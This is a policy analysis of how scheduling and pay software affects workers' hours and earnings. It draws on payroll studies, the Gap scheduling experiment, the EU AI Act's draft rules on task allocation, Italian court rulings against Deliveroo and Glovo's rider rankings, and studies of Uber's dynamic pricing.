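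Short notice of work schedules is much more common at large retail and food chains than in the economy as a whole. The National Women's Law Center (2025) cites an estimate that 27% of all American employees have less than two weeks' notice, compared with close to two-thirds in a 2021 Shift Project survey of workers at these chains. In data from the pandemic, the Shift Project (2022) found that short notice was more common among workers of colour, affecting 67% of men of colour and 68% of women of colour, compared with 62% of white men and white women.

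Many of the Los Angeles workers were also short of money. Just over half said their income changed noticeably from week to week, nearly eight in ten had difficulty paying their bills in a typical month, and about a third doubted they could find $400 for an unexpected expense. Variable hours may have contributed to this, but the survey cannot separate their effect from that of low pay or too little work. More than a third of the workers had fewer than 35 hours a week and wanted more.

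Surveys like this depend on workers' memories. *Earnings Instability* (Ganong, Noel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses bank deposits and records from a payroll company. The University of Chicago's business school says the payroll records ran from 2010 to 2023 and covered two to four million workers at any given time. Among hourly workers who stayed in the same job, the median change in pay from one month to the next was 9%, and in a quarter of months it was at least 21%. Nearly all of this came from changes in hours.

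These records also indicate how typical the worked example is. One week with a loss of $180 would reduce four weeks' pay by about 10%. JPMorganChase Institute's research summary *Earnings instability* (2025) shows that hourly workers' pay is at least 10% below the median of the previous three months in about 15% of months. Four such weeks in a row would be rare, since monthly pay falls by more than 30% in only 3% of months.

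Most of the changes are also temporary, and increases are about as common as decreases, so a worker who loses ten hours this week may well get them back. But Ganong and colleagues found that temporary changes still harm workers. Workers whose pay became less stable also had less stable spending, especially if they had little in the bank, and they were more likely to leave their jobs. From these responses, the researchers estimate that a typical hourly worker would give up 4% to 11% of their income to have pay as stable as a salaried worker's.

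### What the software adds

Employers would cut hours in quiet weeks even without software. They could also cut hours in busy weeks by changing the labour standard. If the shop's head office required each hour of labour to serve six and two-thirds customers instead of six, the budget would fall from 200 hours to 180 even if footfall stayed the same. The employer sets that target and could do the calculation on paper, though scheduling software may make it easier to repeat every week, in every store and for every half-hour of the day.

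Ganong and colleagues come closest to measuring the two parts separately. Using two methods, they estimated that around half of a typical worker's volatility comes from changes in the total hours the employer uses. One method followed workers who moved between firms with more and less stable totals. Unpaid leave, childcare and the seasons explained little. The employer's share was larger when the researchers added other ways employers can affect individual hours, such as scheduling practices. That extra share would also include shifts that managers change by hand, so it does not estimate the effect of software alone.

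At Gap, changes in the number of customers accounted for only 30% of the week-to-week variation in stores' payroll hours, which suggests that customer demand matters less than employers tend to assume. The promotions, deliveries and executive visits that managers complained about caused some of the rest. Forecasting errors probably did too, because a store sets its hours before it knows how many customers will come.

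Individual workers' hours could also rise and fall sharply from week to week while the average stayed fairly stable. Williams and colleagues show this in a plot of the scheduled hours of 21 part-timers at one store over about six months, and they describe the pattern as typical of the stores in their study. A change in the budget cannot explain much of it, because a smaller budget would have lowered the average too. The likelier cause is how the software and managers divided the hours.

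The experiment at Gap tested whether managers could divide working hours differently in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Williams and colleagues assigned 25 of the stores at random and kept three from an earlier pilot in the treatment group, which made 19 treatment stores and nine controls. All the stores already had to publish rotas two weeks ahead and stop using on-call shifts. The treatment stores also tried to use standard start times, give people the same shifts each week and offer a core group of part-timers at least 20 hours. Their staff could swap shifts through an app, and 13 of these stores received extra staffing hours.

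Gap's scheduling software kept producing rotas as before, and managers who applied the new practices usually overrode some or all of its output. Schedules became slightly more consistent, so rotas other than the software's were workable. Leaving aside the experiment's effect, the standard deviation of a worker's weekly hours was on average 71% of their mean hours, or 14.2 hours for someone who averages 20. The new practices reduced this measure by 4% for a worker with average length of service, which would bring 14.2 hours down to about 13.6.

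The business results were more impressive. In the 2018 report, median sales rose by 7% and sales per hour of labour by 5%. A later analysis in *Management Science* found a smaller rise in sales. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* reports that sales rose by 3.3% and labour use fell by 1.8%, raising productivity by 5.1%. These stores belonged to one clothing chain and had managers who agreed to take part, so other employers might not see the same gains.

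In *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*, Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2022) concluded that managers can raise a store's labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. Managers may know things that are missing from the program's data, such as who works well on the tills. But a more productive rota is not necessarily fairer or more stable, and managers can also use overrides to favour friends.

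Neither the Gap experiment nor the payroll study compared workers' hours in the same workplaces before and after an employer adopted scheduling software. They support the limited conclusion that employers cause much of the instability through the total hours they set, and add to it through how they divide those hours among workers. We don't know how much of the instability from dividing hours would disappear if managers went back to paper. It might even grow, since a hurried manager can also produce an erratic rota by hand.

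The software is also hard to separate from the employer's cost target because the target is built into the program. The formula above counts only wages. Williams and colleagues argue that unstable schedules have costs these programs leave out, including staff turnover, poor customer service and the time managers spend repairing rotas. Lateness may be another, since a chapter by Kwon and Raman in Kwon's *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024) links inconsistent schedules to higher rates of lateness and absence. An employer that doesn't measure these costs may believe that the cheapest rota is the most efficient.

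### The case for matching staff to demand

A shop that schedules 200 hours of staff time a week when it may need only 180 spends an extra $360 a week, or $18,720 over a year. A shop with thin margins might close or hire fewer people as a result. According to Williams and colleagues, labour accounts for an estimated 85% of the costs that retail stores can control, and earlier research had found that matching staff to footfall was a major source of profit.

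Some cuts in hours are also hard to avoid. The JPMorganChase Institute gives the example of a caterer that has unusually few orders for the coming month and may not be able to offer its employees their normal hours. Better software might give workers more warning, but they would still lose the pay.

Accurate forecasts can help staff as well as employers when employers use them to move hours instead of cutting them. Quinyx, a scheduling vendor, describes a study by Mani, Kesavan and Swaminathan of 41 stores in one retail chain. Every store was understaffed during its busiest three hours of the day and overstaffed at other times. Moving a shift from a quiet morning to a crowded afternoon would leave total pay unchanged and make the afternoon easier for everyone working then, but it could cause trouble for a worker who collects a child from school at three.

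These arguments support matching the total number of hours to demand. They do not justify giving the whole cut to two people, because the employer in the example saves $360 however the software divides it. The vendor could make the program take stability into account by adding another term to the cost that it minimises:

λ Σᵢ (Hᵢ − Pᵢ)²

Here Hᵢ is the worker's hours on the new rota, Pᵢ is their usual hours, and λ sets how much weight the program gives to stability. Because the formula squares each change, one large cut counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same number of hours. Taking ten hours from each of two workers gives 10² + 10² = 200, while taking one five-hour shift from each of four workers gives 4 × 5² = 100. If workers are available for both rotas, the program would choose the second. The worker in the example would then lose at most $90 instead of $180, and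 the payroll would still be $3,240.

The right weight probably differs between workplaces. Harvard Business Review (2026) reports an analysis of 280 million shifts at 20 American retail chains. It found that the schedule features that affect whether workers stay, such as predictability and fatigue, vary by place and group. Students may want different hours each week, while parents may need the same ones. Kwon also suggests that flexible schedules may be an important source of productivity in shops, so a very high value of λ could be expensive.

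A stability term would spread a cut more evenly but would not increase the budget. At Gap, the average worker in the treatment stores did not get more hours, and about half of the part-timers who answered the final survey still wanted more work.

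## Allocating work by personal behaviour or by neutral criteria

Scheduling software needs some criterion for dividing the hours an employer has set among workers, and in the EU that criterion affects how the law treats the software. The AI Act's employment entry covers AI systems intended to allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". A system that allocates tasks by who is free, who has the right licence or who is nearest generally falls outside that part of the entry.

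### The EU test

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission gives two reasons for singling out the allocation of work by behaviour or personal traits. First, people who get the complex, visible or lucrative assignments may advance, while those who get the repetitive ones may never be promoted. Second, allocating work this way makes it more likely that certain groups will lose out, and it raises concerns about privacy and dignity.

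The Commission reads "behaviour" and "traits" broadly, to include punctuality, reliability measures, customer ratings, personality tests and any productivity traits a system infers about someone. In one of its examples, a law firm's system distributes client work partly by how quickly associates answer emails and whether they join the firm's voluntary activities.

Criteria that keep a work-allocation system out of the high-risk tier must be "objective, neutral, and external" and tied directly to what the job requires. The Commission's examples are the availability that workers enter in a scheduling tool, a forklift permit and a professional accreditation. It adds that allocation by distance to a delivery should "generally" not be high-risk, and that a neutral criterion cannot be a proxy for nationality or ethnicity. The system must rely only on such criteria, so a vendor that adds a punctuality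 score to an availability-based scheduler makes it high-risk.

Two of the Commission's examples, the retail scheduler described earlier and a courier app, fall on opposite sides of the line:

| | Retail or logistics scheduler | Courier app that suggests busy areas |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Punctuality, missed shifts, accepted and declined offers, ratings | Weather, past orders, traffic |
| Output | A ranking of workers for each slot, and the assigned shifts | A notice that an area is likely to be busy at a certain time |
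| If the worker declines | Lower priority after refusing a "priority offer" | No penalty, and no specific record of who ignored the notice |
| Effect on later work | Less important and possibly fewer shifts, with lower variable pay | None |
| Classification | High-risk | Not high-risk |

The two systems differ both in the data they use and in what happens to a worker who declines, so comparing them does not show which difference matters more. An app could suggest areas using only weather and traffic data, then give priority to couriers who follow its suggestions. It would probably be high-risk, because the Commission says elsewhere in the draft that a system evaluates workers' behaviour if it assesses them for declining tasks.

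### Deliveroo's booking times

Italian courts dealt with rankings of this kind before the EU had an AI Act. The best-known case concerned riders for the food delivery company Deliveroo, who could book work sessions for the following week through an online calendar. Three unions sued in December 2019, and on 31 December 2020 the Tribunale di Bologna, a court of first instance, ruled that the booking system was discriminatory.

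The calendar opened at three times each Monday, and each rider's statistics determined when it opened for them. A rider who had been in all three groups told the court roughly how many hours he could book in each.

| Calendar opens | Riders admitted | Hours one rider could book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The 15% with the best statistics | Up to 40 |
| 15:00 | The next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Everyone else | One or two, sometimes none |

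These hours come from the memory of one person, a witness for the unions. But Deliveroo's witness agreed that early access gave riders more choice and worked as an incentive.

The statistics combined two indices, calculated over the last 14 days worked. The reliability index fell when a rider neither cancelled a booked session nor logged in during its first 15 minutes. The participation index counted how often a rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, when most people order food. The same rider said that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81%, which was enough to move him from the 15:00 group to the 17:00 group.

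A low score was probably also hard to improve. Riders who entered the calendar at 17:00 could book only the sessions that others had not taken, so they had less chance of getting the weekend evenings that would have raised their participation.

The unions' main complaint was about strikes. A rider who joined a strike by staying away from a booked session got a lower reliability score, and also a lower participation score if the session was on a weekend evening. Deliveroo replied that strikers could log in and refuse every order. However, the app only let riders log in from inside the zone they had booked, so strikers would have had to travel there first. The court thought cancelling in advance would not work either, because the company could then find replacements and the strike would have no effect.

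Deliveroo acknowledged that its system had no information about why a rider was absent and did not try to collect any, which the unions called blindness. The system treated someone who skipped a session on a whim in the same way as someone who was on strike, ill, disabled or looking after a sick child. The court held that this equal treatment was indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The formal finding concerned strikers, because Italian case law treats union activity as a form of protected belief, but the court applied the same reasoning to the other absences.

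The court also concluded that Deliveroo could take the reasons for an absence into account when it wanted to, and had chosen not to do so for strikes or illness. Deliveroo's witness explained that staff did correct a rider's statistics in two situations, when an accident prevented the rider from working consecutive shifts and when the company's site crashed. In those cases, a program simulated the rider's attendance.

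An employer can justify indirect discrimination by proving that the rule has a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary. Deliveroo argued mainly that its riders were self-employed, so their reasons were irrelevant. The court found this too abstract and noted that the company had never explained exactly how it calculated the statistics.

The ruling is narrower than commonly believed. The court objected that riders could not excuse an absence by proving a reason that the law protects. It did not object to ranking riders or to encouraging them to cancel early. On that reasoning, Deliveroo might have kept the three booking times if it had added a procedure for excuses, although riders would then have had to tell the company about their health, families and union activity.

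Purificato (2021), in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo’s algorithm*, reports that the court ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision on its website and in a national newspaper, and to pay damages to the unions. By then, Deliveroo had stopped using statistics to decide when riders could book, effective 2 November 2020. Lomas, in *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*, quotes Deliveroo as saying that the judgment concerned an optional model it no longer used anywhere.

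A similar booking system today would count as allocating work by personal behaviour under EU rules. The Commission gives the example of a system that withholds delivery slots from workers with low acceptance rates. But a ranking based on two indices and fixed percentage cut-offs may be ordinary software and not AI, in which case the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply to it. The Bologna court did not have to consider whether the system was AI, because discrimination law applies whatever kind of software an employer uses.

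### Glovo's excellence score

The later case against Foodinho, the Italian company of the delivery platform Glovo, fits less easily into the EU's distinction between personal behaviour and neutral criteria. Foodinho gave each courier an "excellence score", and couriers with higher scores could book slots earlier. The score depended on customer ratings, deliveries over the past 28 days, missed sessions and work at "high-demand hours", which were around dinner time at weekends and on holidays.

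On 17 November 2023 the Tribunale di Palermo held that three of these criteria were discriminatory:

- Counting deliveries disadvantaged couriers who were less productive because of age, disability or family circumstances.
- Rewarding high-demand hours disadvantaged the same groups. It also disadvantaged observant Jews, who had fewer such hours open to them because of the Sabbath. The court was less sure about the other faiths that the unions had named, because Muslims and Adventists did not seem to be harmed by hours that fell only on Saturdays and Sundays, and Christians could work on Sundays.
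- Penalising missed sessions disadvantaged strikers, even though this criterion made up only 5% of the score.

Foodinho objected that slots rarely filled up, so having to book late did couriers little harm. The court answered that a disadvantage exists even if it is rare, and that choosing one's hours first is an advantage whether or not it brings more orders. It also rejected the idea that strikers could avoid the penalty by declaring why they were absent, because they were entitled to strike without declaring it. The Bologna court might have accepted a procedure for excusing absences, but by this reasoning the Palermo court would not have accepted one for strikers.

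The unions identified no individual courier whom the score had harmed. Italian law allows unions to challenge a rule that could harm a group, so the judgment establishes that the score was unlawful but not how many hours anyone lost because of it. The company also weakened its own case by presenting the score as a protection for other couriers and never arguing that it needed more people on the road at weekend dinner times. The court indicated that it could have weighed such a business need, so a better-prepared platform might win.

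The court ordered Foodinho to consult the unions and then draw up a plan to remove the discrimination, to pay the unions €40,000, and to publish the judgment on its recruitment page for at least 30 days. The unions could also have the judgment printed in a national newspaper at the company's expense. The court refused to add a daily fine for delay because compliance meant substantially reorganising the business. It also found no legal basis for ordering an impact assessment of the company's automated systems.

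Italy's data protection authority examined the same score under EU data protection law. It found that Foodinho had broken the requirement to provide safeguards for people subject to automated decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms*. According to the authority's summary, reposted by PogoWasRight, the fine was €2.6 million, and Foodinho used a formula that penalised couriers for rejecting orders or accepting them slowly.

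That was in 2021, and the excellence score was still in use when the unions went to court in Palermo. The authority carried out further inspections between December 2022 and July 2023 (Garante Privacy, 2024) and then fined the company again. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) records that Foodinho must also prevent discriminatory uses of reputation scores based on customer feedback. The €5 million fine covered other breaches too, so its size does not show how seriously the authority took the ranking.

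Unions are likely to bring more such claims. NIdiL CGIL, one of the unions behind both cases, published a manual, *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), with a chapter on algorithmic and anti-union discrimination that includes the two rulings.

### When neutral criteria are not neutral

In Palermo, the high-demand criterion largely measured when people could work. The Commission treats availability as neutral if a worker enters it in a form, but a score based on the hours someone has actually worked records behaviour. Both can reflect the same limit on when someone can work. For example, one cleaner marks every Saturday as unavailable because of childcare. Another with the same problem leaves Saturdays open, hoping that a grandparent can help, but usually has to turn the shift down and so builds up a history of declined offers.

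**Availability.** It is hard to object to software that does not offer Saturday shifts to someone who cannot work on Saturdays. It is unfair, however, for the software to count that limited availability against the person on other days. If two cleaners are both free on Tuesday morning, a scheduler might give the shift to the one who is available on more days, as in the earlier shop example. The other cleaner, whose availability may be limited by childcare, a disability or a religious rule, would then lose a shift they could have worked.

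The Commission's explanation of the distinction seems to fit only the Saturday case. It describes neutral factors as ones that "preclude the execution of the required tasks", such as unavailability or an inadequate location. Having fewer free days than a colleague does not stop someone from working on Tuesday. However, the draft lists availability as a neutral criterion without separating its use to exclude people from its use to rank them, and a vendor could rely on that.

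The ban on proxies is unlikely to help the cleaner, as it mentions only nationality and ethnicity. However, the Commission says that neutral criteria must not be covered by EU discrimination law, which also prohibits indirect discrimination based on sex, disability or religion. If that condition extended to indirect effects, availability would stop being neutral wherever it disadvantaged mothers or observant Jews. This would protect more workers, but it would require vendors to predict the family lives of their customers' staff, and it would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's use of availability as an example of a neutral criterion.

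**Distance.** A cleaning agency has 30 jobs a week in a city centre and 20 cleaners who can all get there on time. Ten live in the centre and ten in a suburb where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. If the software always picks the nearest free cleaner, and the central cleaners have time for all the jobs, they get an average of three each and the suburban cleaners get none. Dividing the jobs equally would give all 20 cleaners an average of one and a half.

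The nearest-first rule serves a legitimate purpose because it saves travel time and fuel. But it now divides the work along ethnic lines, so the Commission's ban on proxies might apply. The draft does not explain whether a proxy must be deliberate or how strong the correlation must be. A vendor that sells the same program in fifty cities cannot easily know where the problem will arise.

The 20 cleaners compete for the same jobs, which would matter in a discrimination claim. Foodinho let couriers fail its facial recognition check eight times in Palermo and 18 times in L'Aquila, and the unions called this geographical discrimination. The Tribunale di Palermo disagreed, partly because couriers in different cities do not compete for the same slots.

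A scheduler can use a neutral input to predict workers' reliability. For example, a vendor might train a model on three years of attendance records and find that people with fewer than four open days a week cancel more often. The finished scheduler uses only each worker's availability, but it gives lower priority to anyone below four days. A worker who has never missed a shift can therefore lose priority because others with similar availability cancelled. The Commission's reference to "inferred productivity traits" probably covers this scheduler, but an inspector who checked only the list of inputs would miss the prediction.

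The courier app in the Commission's example stays outside the high-risk tier partly because nobody keeps a specific record of who ignored its suggestions. But delivery platforms usually track couriers' locations to assign orders. Months later, a company could compare those locations with the app's suggestions and rank couriers by how often they complied. The ranking would count as evaluation of behaviour, even though the couriers' screen would not have changed.

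Couriers would struggle to find out whether their personal behaviour affects the work they are given. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* reports that two researchers took apart Glovo's courier app and found a "hidden rating score" that matched none of the scores the company showed to couriers. They could not establish whether Glovo based any decisions on it.

### Neutral criteria and the terms of work

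A scheduler that uses only workers' availability may still be high-risk, because the employment entry separately covers decisions on the terms of work, which include significant changes to regular hours. On this reading, a vendor that removes every behavioural input avoids only one part of the entry.

However, the Commission writes in the draft that systems using only neutral criteria fall outside "the use case listed in point 4(b)". Point 4(b) is the whole entry on managing workers, including terms of work, promotion, dismissal and monitoring. Taken literally, the sentence would exempt an availability-based scheduler even if it halved someone's regular hours.

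The Commission probably did not mean that, since the sentence comes from a passage that deals only with task allocation. Another of its examples is also evidence against that reading. In it, a public administration uses AI to assign teachers and doctors to posts by exam results, seniority, vacancies and preferred locations. The Commission classifies the system as high-risk because it determines working conditions and careers. It does not rely on exam results, though these arguably describe the person. The simplest fix would be for the final guidelines to say that neutral criteria take a system out of the task-allocation part only.

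### Inputs and outcomes

The best argument for the EU's distinction is that vendors can apply it before they sell anything, because they know which data their software uses, but not how many of a customer's staff have young children. The distinction also keeps a great deal of ordinary logistics software out of the high-risk category, such as programs that send the nearest van or check who may drive a forklift. Some lawyers already find the EU's approach too broad. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) lists the Commission's approach to task allocation among the draft's "expansive interpretations".

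Behavioural scores also cause some harms that neutral criteria do not. A worker can change an availability form today, whereas a missed session stayed in a Deliveroo rider's statistics for 14 working days and reduced the rider's choice of future work. Scores can discourage people from using their rights. A union official told the Bologna court that riders were reluctant to strike because they expected to lose later shifts as well as the day's pay. If the high-risk duties persuade vendors to leave out such scores, workers gain something even when their hours stay the same.

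A worker can lose the same shifts whether a tool allocates work by personal behaviour or by neutral criteria. One scheduling tool might cut someone from five shifts to three for repeated lateness, while another makes the same cut because it gives priority to colleagues who are available on more days. The first worker gets the protection of a tested and documented system with human oversight. The second, who has done nothing wrong, gets it only if the cut counts as a decision on the terms of work.

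Discrimination law covers outcomes, but workers and unions need evidence to use it. The unions had to go to court before Foodinho gave them some of the information they had requested. In a comparison of the two Italian rulings, De Petris (2024), a researcher at the University of Milan, treats transparency rights as central to effective protection against collective algorithmic discrimination. The AI Act requires documentation for high-risk systems, so evidence is likely to be harder to get when a tool falls outside that category because it uses only neutral criteria.

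The Commission could keep the distinction between personal behaviour and neutral criteria but narrow the gap it leaves. It could treat availability, licences and distance as neutral when they exclude people who cannot do a task, but not when they rank people who can. The rules would then cover the cleaner who is free on Tuesday. They would also cover every program that sends the nearest van, unless the Commission limited the change to rankings that affect how much work people get over weeks or months. With that limit, vendors would have to estimate the effect before selling the product, a kind of prediction that the current distinction does not require.

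## How task allocation and pricing set pay

When scheduling software gives a shop assistant fewer shifts, they work fewer hours at the same hourly wage. Delivery and ride-hailing platforms mostly pay by the job, so their software can change a worker's income through how much paid work it offers, which jobs it offers and what each job pays.

### Three routes from software to income

Suppose a courier logs in to a delivery app for eight hours. Each delivery pays $8 and takes 20 minutes, and the platform pays nothing for waiting. With 18 deliveries, the courier spends six hours delivering and two waiting, and earns $144, or $18 an hour. The platform then recruits more couriers, but the number of orders stays the same. The courier now makes 15 deliveries, waits for three hours and earns $120, or $15 an hour, although every delivery still pays $8.

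Hourly earnings are the product of three numbers:

earnings per logged-in hour = share of time on paid jobs × jobs per paid hour × pay per job

| Change | Share of time on paid jobs | Jobs per paid hour | Pay per job | Earnings per logged-in hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75% | 3 | $8 | $18.00 |
| More waiting | 62.5% | 3 | $8 | $15.00 |
| Slower jobs (25 minutes each) | 75% | 2.4 | $8 | $14.40 |
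| Lower rate | 75% | 3 | $7 | $15.75 |

Only the lower rate would look like a pay cut, yet in this example it reduces the courier's earnings the least. The app could make jobs slower just by sending the courier to restaurants that take longer to hand over the food.

Platforms that do not pay workers for waiting have little reason to keep waits short. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) explains that Uber pays its British drivers only for driving to a passenger and completing the trip. Extra drivers on standby therefore cost the company very little, and passengers get a car sooner.

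A legal minimum can also exclude waiting time. A 2020 California ballot measure, sponsored by Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart, guarantees drivers 120% of the local minimum wage, but only after the app has given them a job, according to Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*. At the state's 2025 minimum of $16.50, the guarantee is $19.80 an hour, which falls to $9.90 an hour for a driver who spends half the time waiting.

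### Rates that vary by person

Uber originally paid British drivers by distance and time and took a fixed commission of 20% of the fare, later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London and began calculating the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The calculation uses the place, the time, the likelihood that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

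Dynamic pay can be the same for everyone. If an app adds £3 to every trip from a stadium after a match, all the drivers there get the same offer. The American legal scholar Veena Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for the practice of collecting detailed data on how people work and using it to calculate their individual pay or put them in pay bands. For example, an app's data might show that one driver accepts almost any trip for £9 while another usually refuses anything below £12. The app could then offer the first driver £9 and the second £12 for the same trip. As with price discrimination, the calculation doesn't have to use anyone's race or sex.

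*Data Laws at Work* (Dubal, 2025) argues that existing employment law does not address some of the harms these systems cause, because the systems keep comparing workers with each other instead of judging whether each has done the job. But unequal earnings do not prove that a company sets individual rates. Equitable Growth cites research co-authored by Uber's chief economist in which women earned about 7% less than men, although neither the pay formula nor the dispatch algorithm used gender.

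Some evidence suggests that platforms tailor their offers. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors in 2024 that the focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. Equitable Growth mentions a test in which California drivers found that Uber and Lyft offered them different pay for the same work. Dubal's theory predicts such differences, but random price tests would look the same to the drivers. *FairFare* (2025), a study of American ride-hailing data by Calacci and colleagues, notes that Uber says on its website that it may test pricing in ways it does not describe.

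### The Uber drivers' records

The Oxford study by Binns and colleagues has much better data on how pay changed. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers use their legal right to copies of their personal data. 258 British drivers contributed Uber's records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after.

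An Uber driver's hourly pay depends on which hours are counted. Uber counts only the time a driver spends travelling to a passenger and carrying them. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver is logged in and ready to take a trip.

| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and before drivers' costs | Year before | Year after | Change |
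|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's definition of working time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| The tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

The two results differ because of the time drivers spend waiting for jobs. Dividing the tribunal figure by Uber's implies that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on jobs before the change and 53% after it. If the share had stayed at 60%, pay on the tribunal's definition would have fallen only to about £21.54. Most of the loss therefore came from unpaid time, as in the courier example. In most months from 2023 onwards, drivers spent longer waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

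Averages also hid differences between drivers. Of the 114 with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before. Neither hours nor experience explained the difference. The drivers who did better accepted a slightly larger share of the trips they were offered. This is consistent with a suspicion among drivers that refusing trips leads to fewer offers, but accepting more trips would also reduce waiting even if the software did not penalise refusals.

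Uber's cut of the fare became much more variable. It averaged 25% across trips, as before, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to keep a larger percentage of expensive fares, so its share of total fares can be higher than its average cut per trip. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%.

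Binns and colleagues estimate that Uber kept £8.47 per hour of driving, before its other costs, from January 2020 to February 2022, and £11.70 after it introduced dynamic pricing, a rise of 38%. The first period includes most of the pandemic. If the figures are not adjusted for inflation, it also accounts for part of the rise.

The least convincing finding is that pay became unpredictable. The researchers trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below zero is worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, which suggests that drivers' experience had suddenly become useless. But a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. Uber changed how it recorded some trip data in February 2022, so the sudden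 failure may partly reflect that change. Models trained on 2023 trips also predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers could have learned the new pattern.

Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the study's figures and that some of the study's claims were "totally false". In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, the company says that drivers see what a trip will pay before accepting it and get a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber received. It also says that the average percentage it takes has been stable for several years, which is compatible with the study's average of 25%. Uber does not address waiting time in these replies.

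A more serious limitation, which Binns and colleagues acknowledge, is that they cannot separate the effects of dynamic pricing from those of other changes in the same period, such as the number of drivers or passengers. Drivers at a workshop complained of a recruitment drive, which could have increased waiting even under the old formula. The 258 volunteers, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, may also have had more trouble with the company than most.

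### Other platforms and the value of flexibility

American data show a similar split of the fare. In the *FairFare* data, 45 drivers recorded 76,625 rides between January 2017 and November 2024. Customers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received $13.60 in base pay and $2.82 in tips. The platforms' fees were 30% of what customers paid.

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) finds that all seven companies it examined in the United States set pay without negotiation, and that all but Amazon Flex use opaque, changing algorithms to do so. Human Rights Watch interviewed 95 workers between 2021 and 2023 and surveyed another 127 in Texas. The median wage in the survey was $5.12 an hour, almost 30% below the federal minimum of $7.25. This figure subtracts expenses and the value of benefits an employee would receive, so it is lower than the cash workers took home. The survey was not a random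 sample, so its median cannot be generalized to all platform workers in Texas. One Houston driver described earning $20 in some hours and $2 in others.

*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) draws on interviews in India with 16 gig workers and 21 other people with knowledge of the industry. Workers did not understand how apps distributed orders, and some thought the apps favoured new recruits or people who worked longer hours. The study also reports sudden rate changes, and penalties that could wipe out a week's income. Some apps, however, showed workers their earnings in real time and explained when extra pay applied. The interviews are too few to establish how common these practices are, or whether the workers were right about the allocation rules.

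Platforms argue that people choose this work because it is flexible. Uber told the BBC that thousands of drivers continue to make "the positive choice" to work through its app. A parent who can log off when a child's school calls might reasonably accept lower pay for that freedom. Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 Pew Research Center survey in which only 31% of current or recent platform workers called the work their main source of income. So many of the others may value choosing their hours more than earning a steady wage.

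Flexibility is worth less to workers who have no other work available. Kumar and Narayanan found that many Indian gig workers took the work because they had few other options, and they cite a survey in which 85% of respondents worked more than eight hours a day. The earlier estimate that hourly employees would give up part of their income for steadier pay suggests that they value stability too.

Uber's drivers could choose their hours under the old formula too, so flexible hours do not require individual or unpredictable rates. Unpaid waiting is harder to separate from flexibility. A platform that paid for all logged-in time would probably have to limit how many people could log in at once, and some would lose the freedom to start whenever they liked. A few drivers at the Oxford workshop seemed willing to make that trade. One suggested that Uber should advise drivers which hours to work,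 so that they spent less time on standby.

### Pay software in ordinary workplaces

In Equitable Growth's paper, Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón looked for similar pay systems outside the gig economy. They reviewed 500 vendors of AI products for managing workers and judged that 20 were at high risk of producing algorithmic wage discrimination. Five of the 20 served customer service, four health care, one delivery and one manufacturing, while the other nine sold to several industries. Sixteen linked their products to payroll or human resources systems.

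Dubal and Negrón distinguish products that shape pay structures, such as bonus tiers, from those that calculate an individual's wage. A call centre might use the first kind to decide that agents need a customer rating of 4.6 for a bonus, and the second to reduce one agent's bonus after a bad week. A vendor could include both in a product it markets as performance management.

The review shows what some products can probably do, but not what employers do with them. Its wording is often tentative, saying that vendors "appear" to offer a feature or that the authors "suspect" customers of using it. It names large companies that use some of the products, but a company can buy software for reviewing calls without letting it set anyone's pay. The 20 vendors are only 4% of those reviewed, and the number of vendors does not show how many workers are affected.

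Monitoring can affect pay in simpler ways. Equitable Growth repeats a White House example of a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to score drivers' safety. The system wrongly penalised drivers when other cars cut in front of them, so the drivers lost a bonus.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* points out that pay-setting software is usually a set of rules inside scheduling, timekeeping and payroll programs rather than a separate tool. These rules include automatic deductions and flags that determine who is eligible for a payment. Suppose a timekeeping program deducts a half-hour lunch from every shift. An assistant on $18 an hour who works through lunch loses $9 each time, even though the hourly wage hasn't changed. Lawmakers tend to regard this kind of record-keeping as routine, and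 it may not involve AI.

### Where customer pricing ends and pay begins

The European Commission's draft guidelines treat an AI system that sets ride-hailing drivers' pay as high-risk. A system that sets customers' prices can stay outside the high-risk tier if it does not structure the drivers' pay. Whether a pricing system structures pay depends on how the platform divides the fare.

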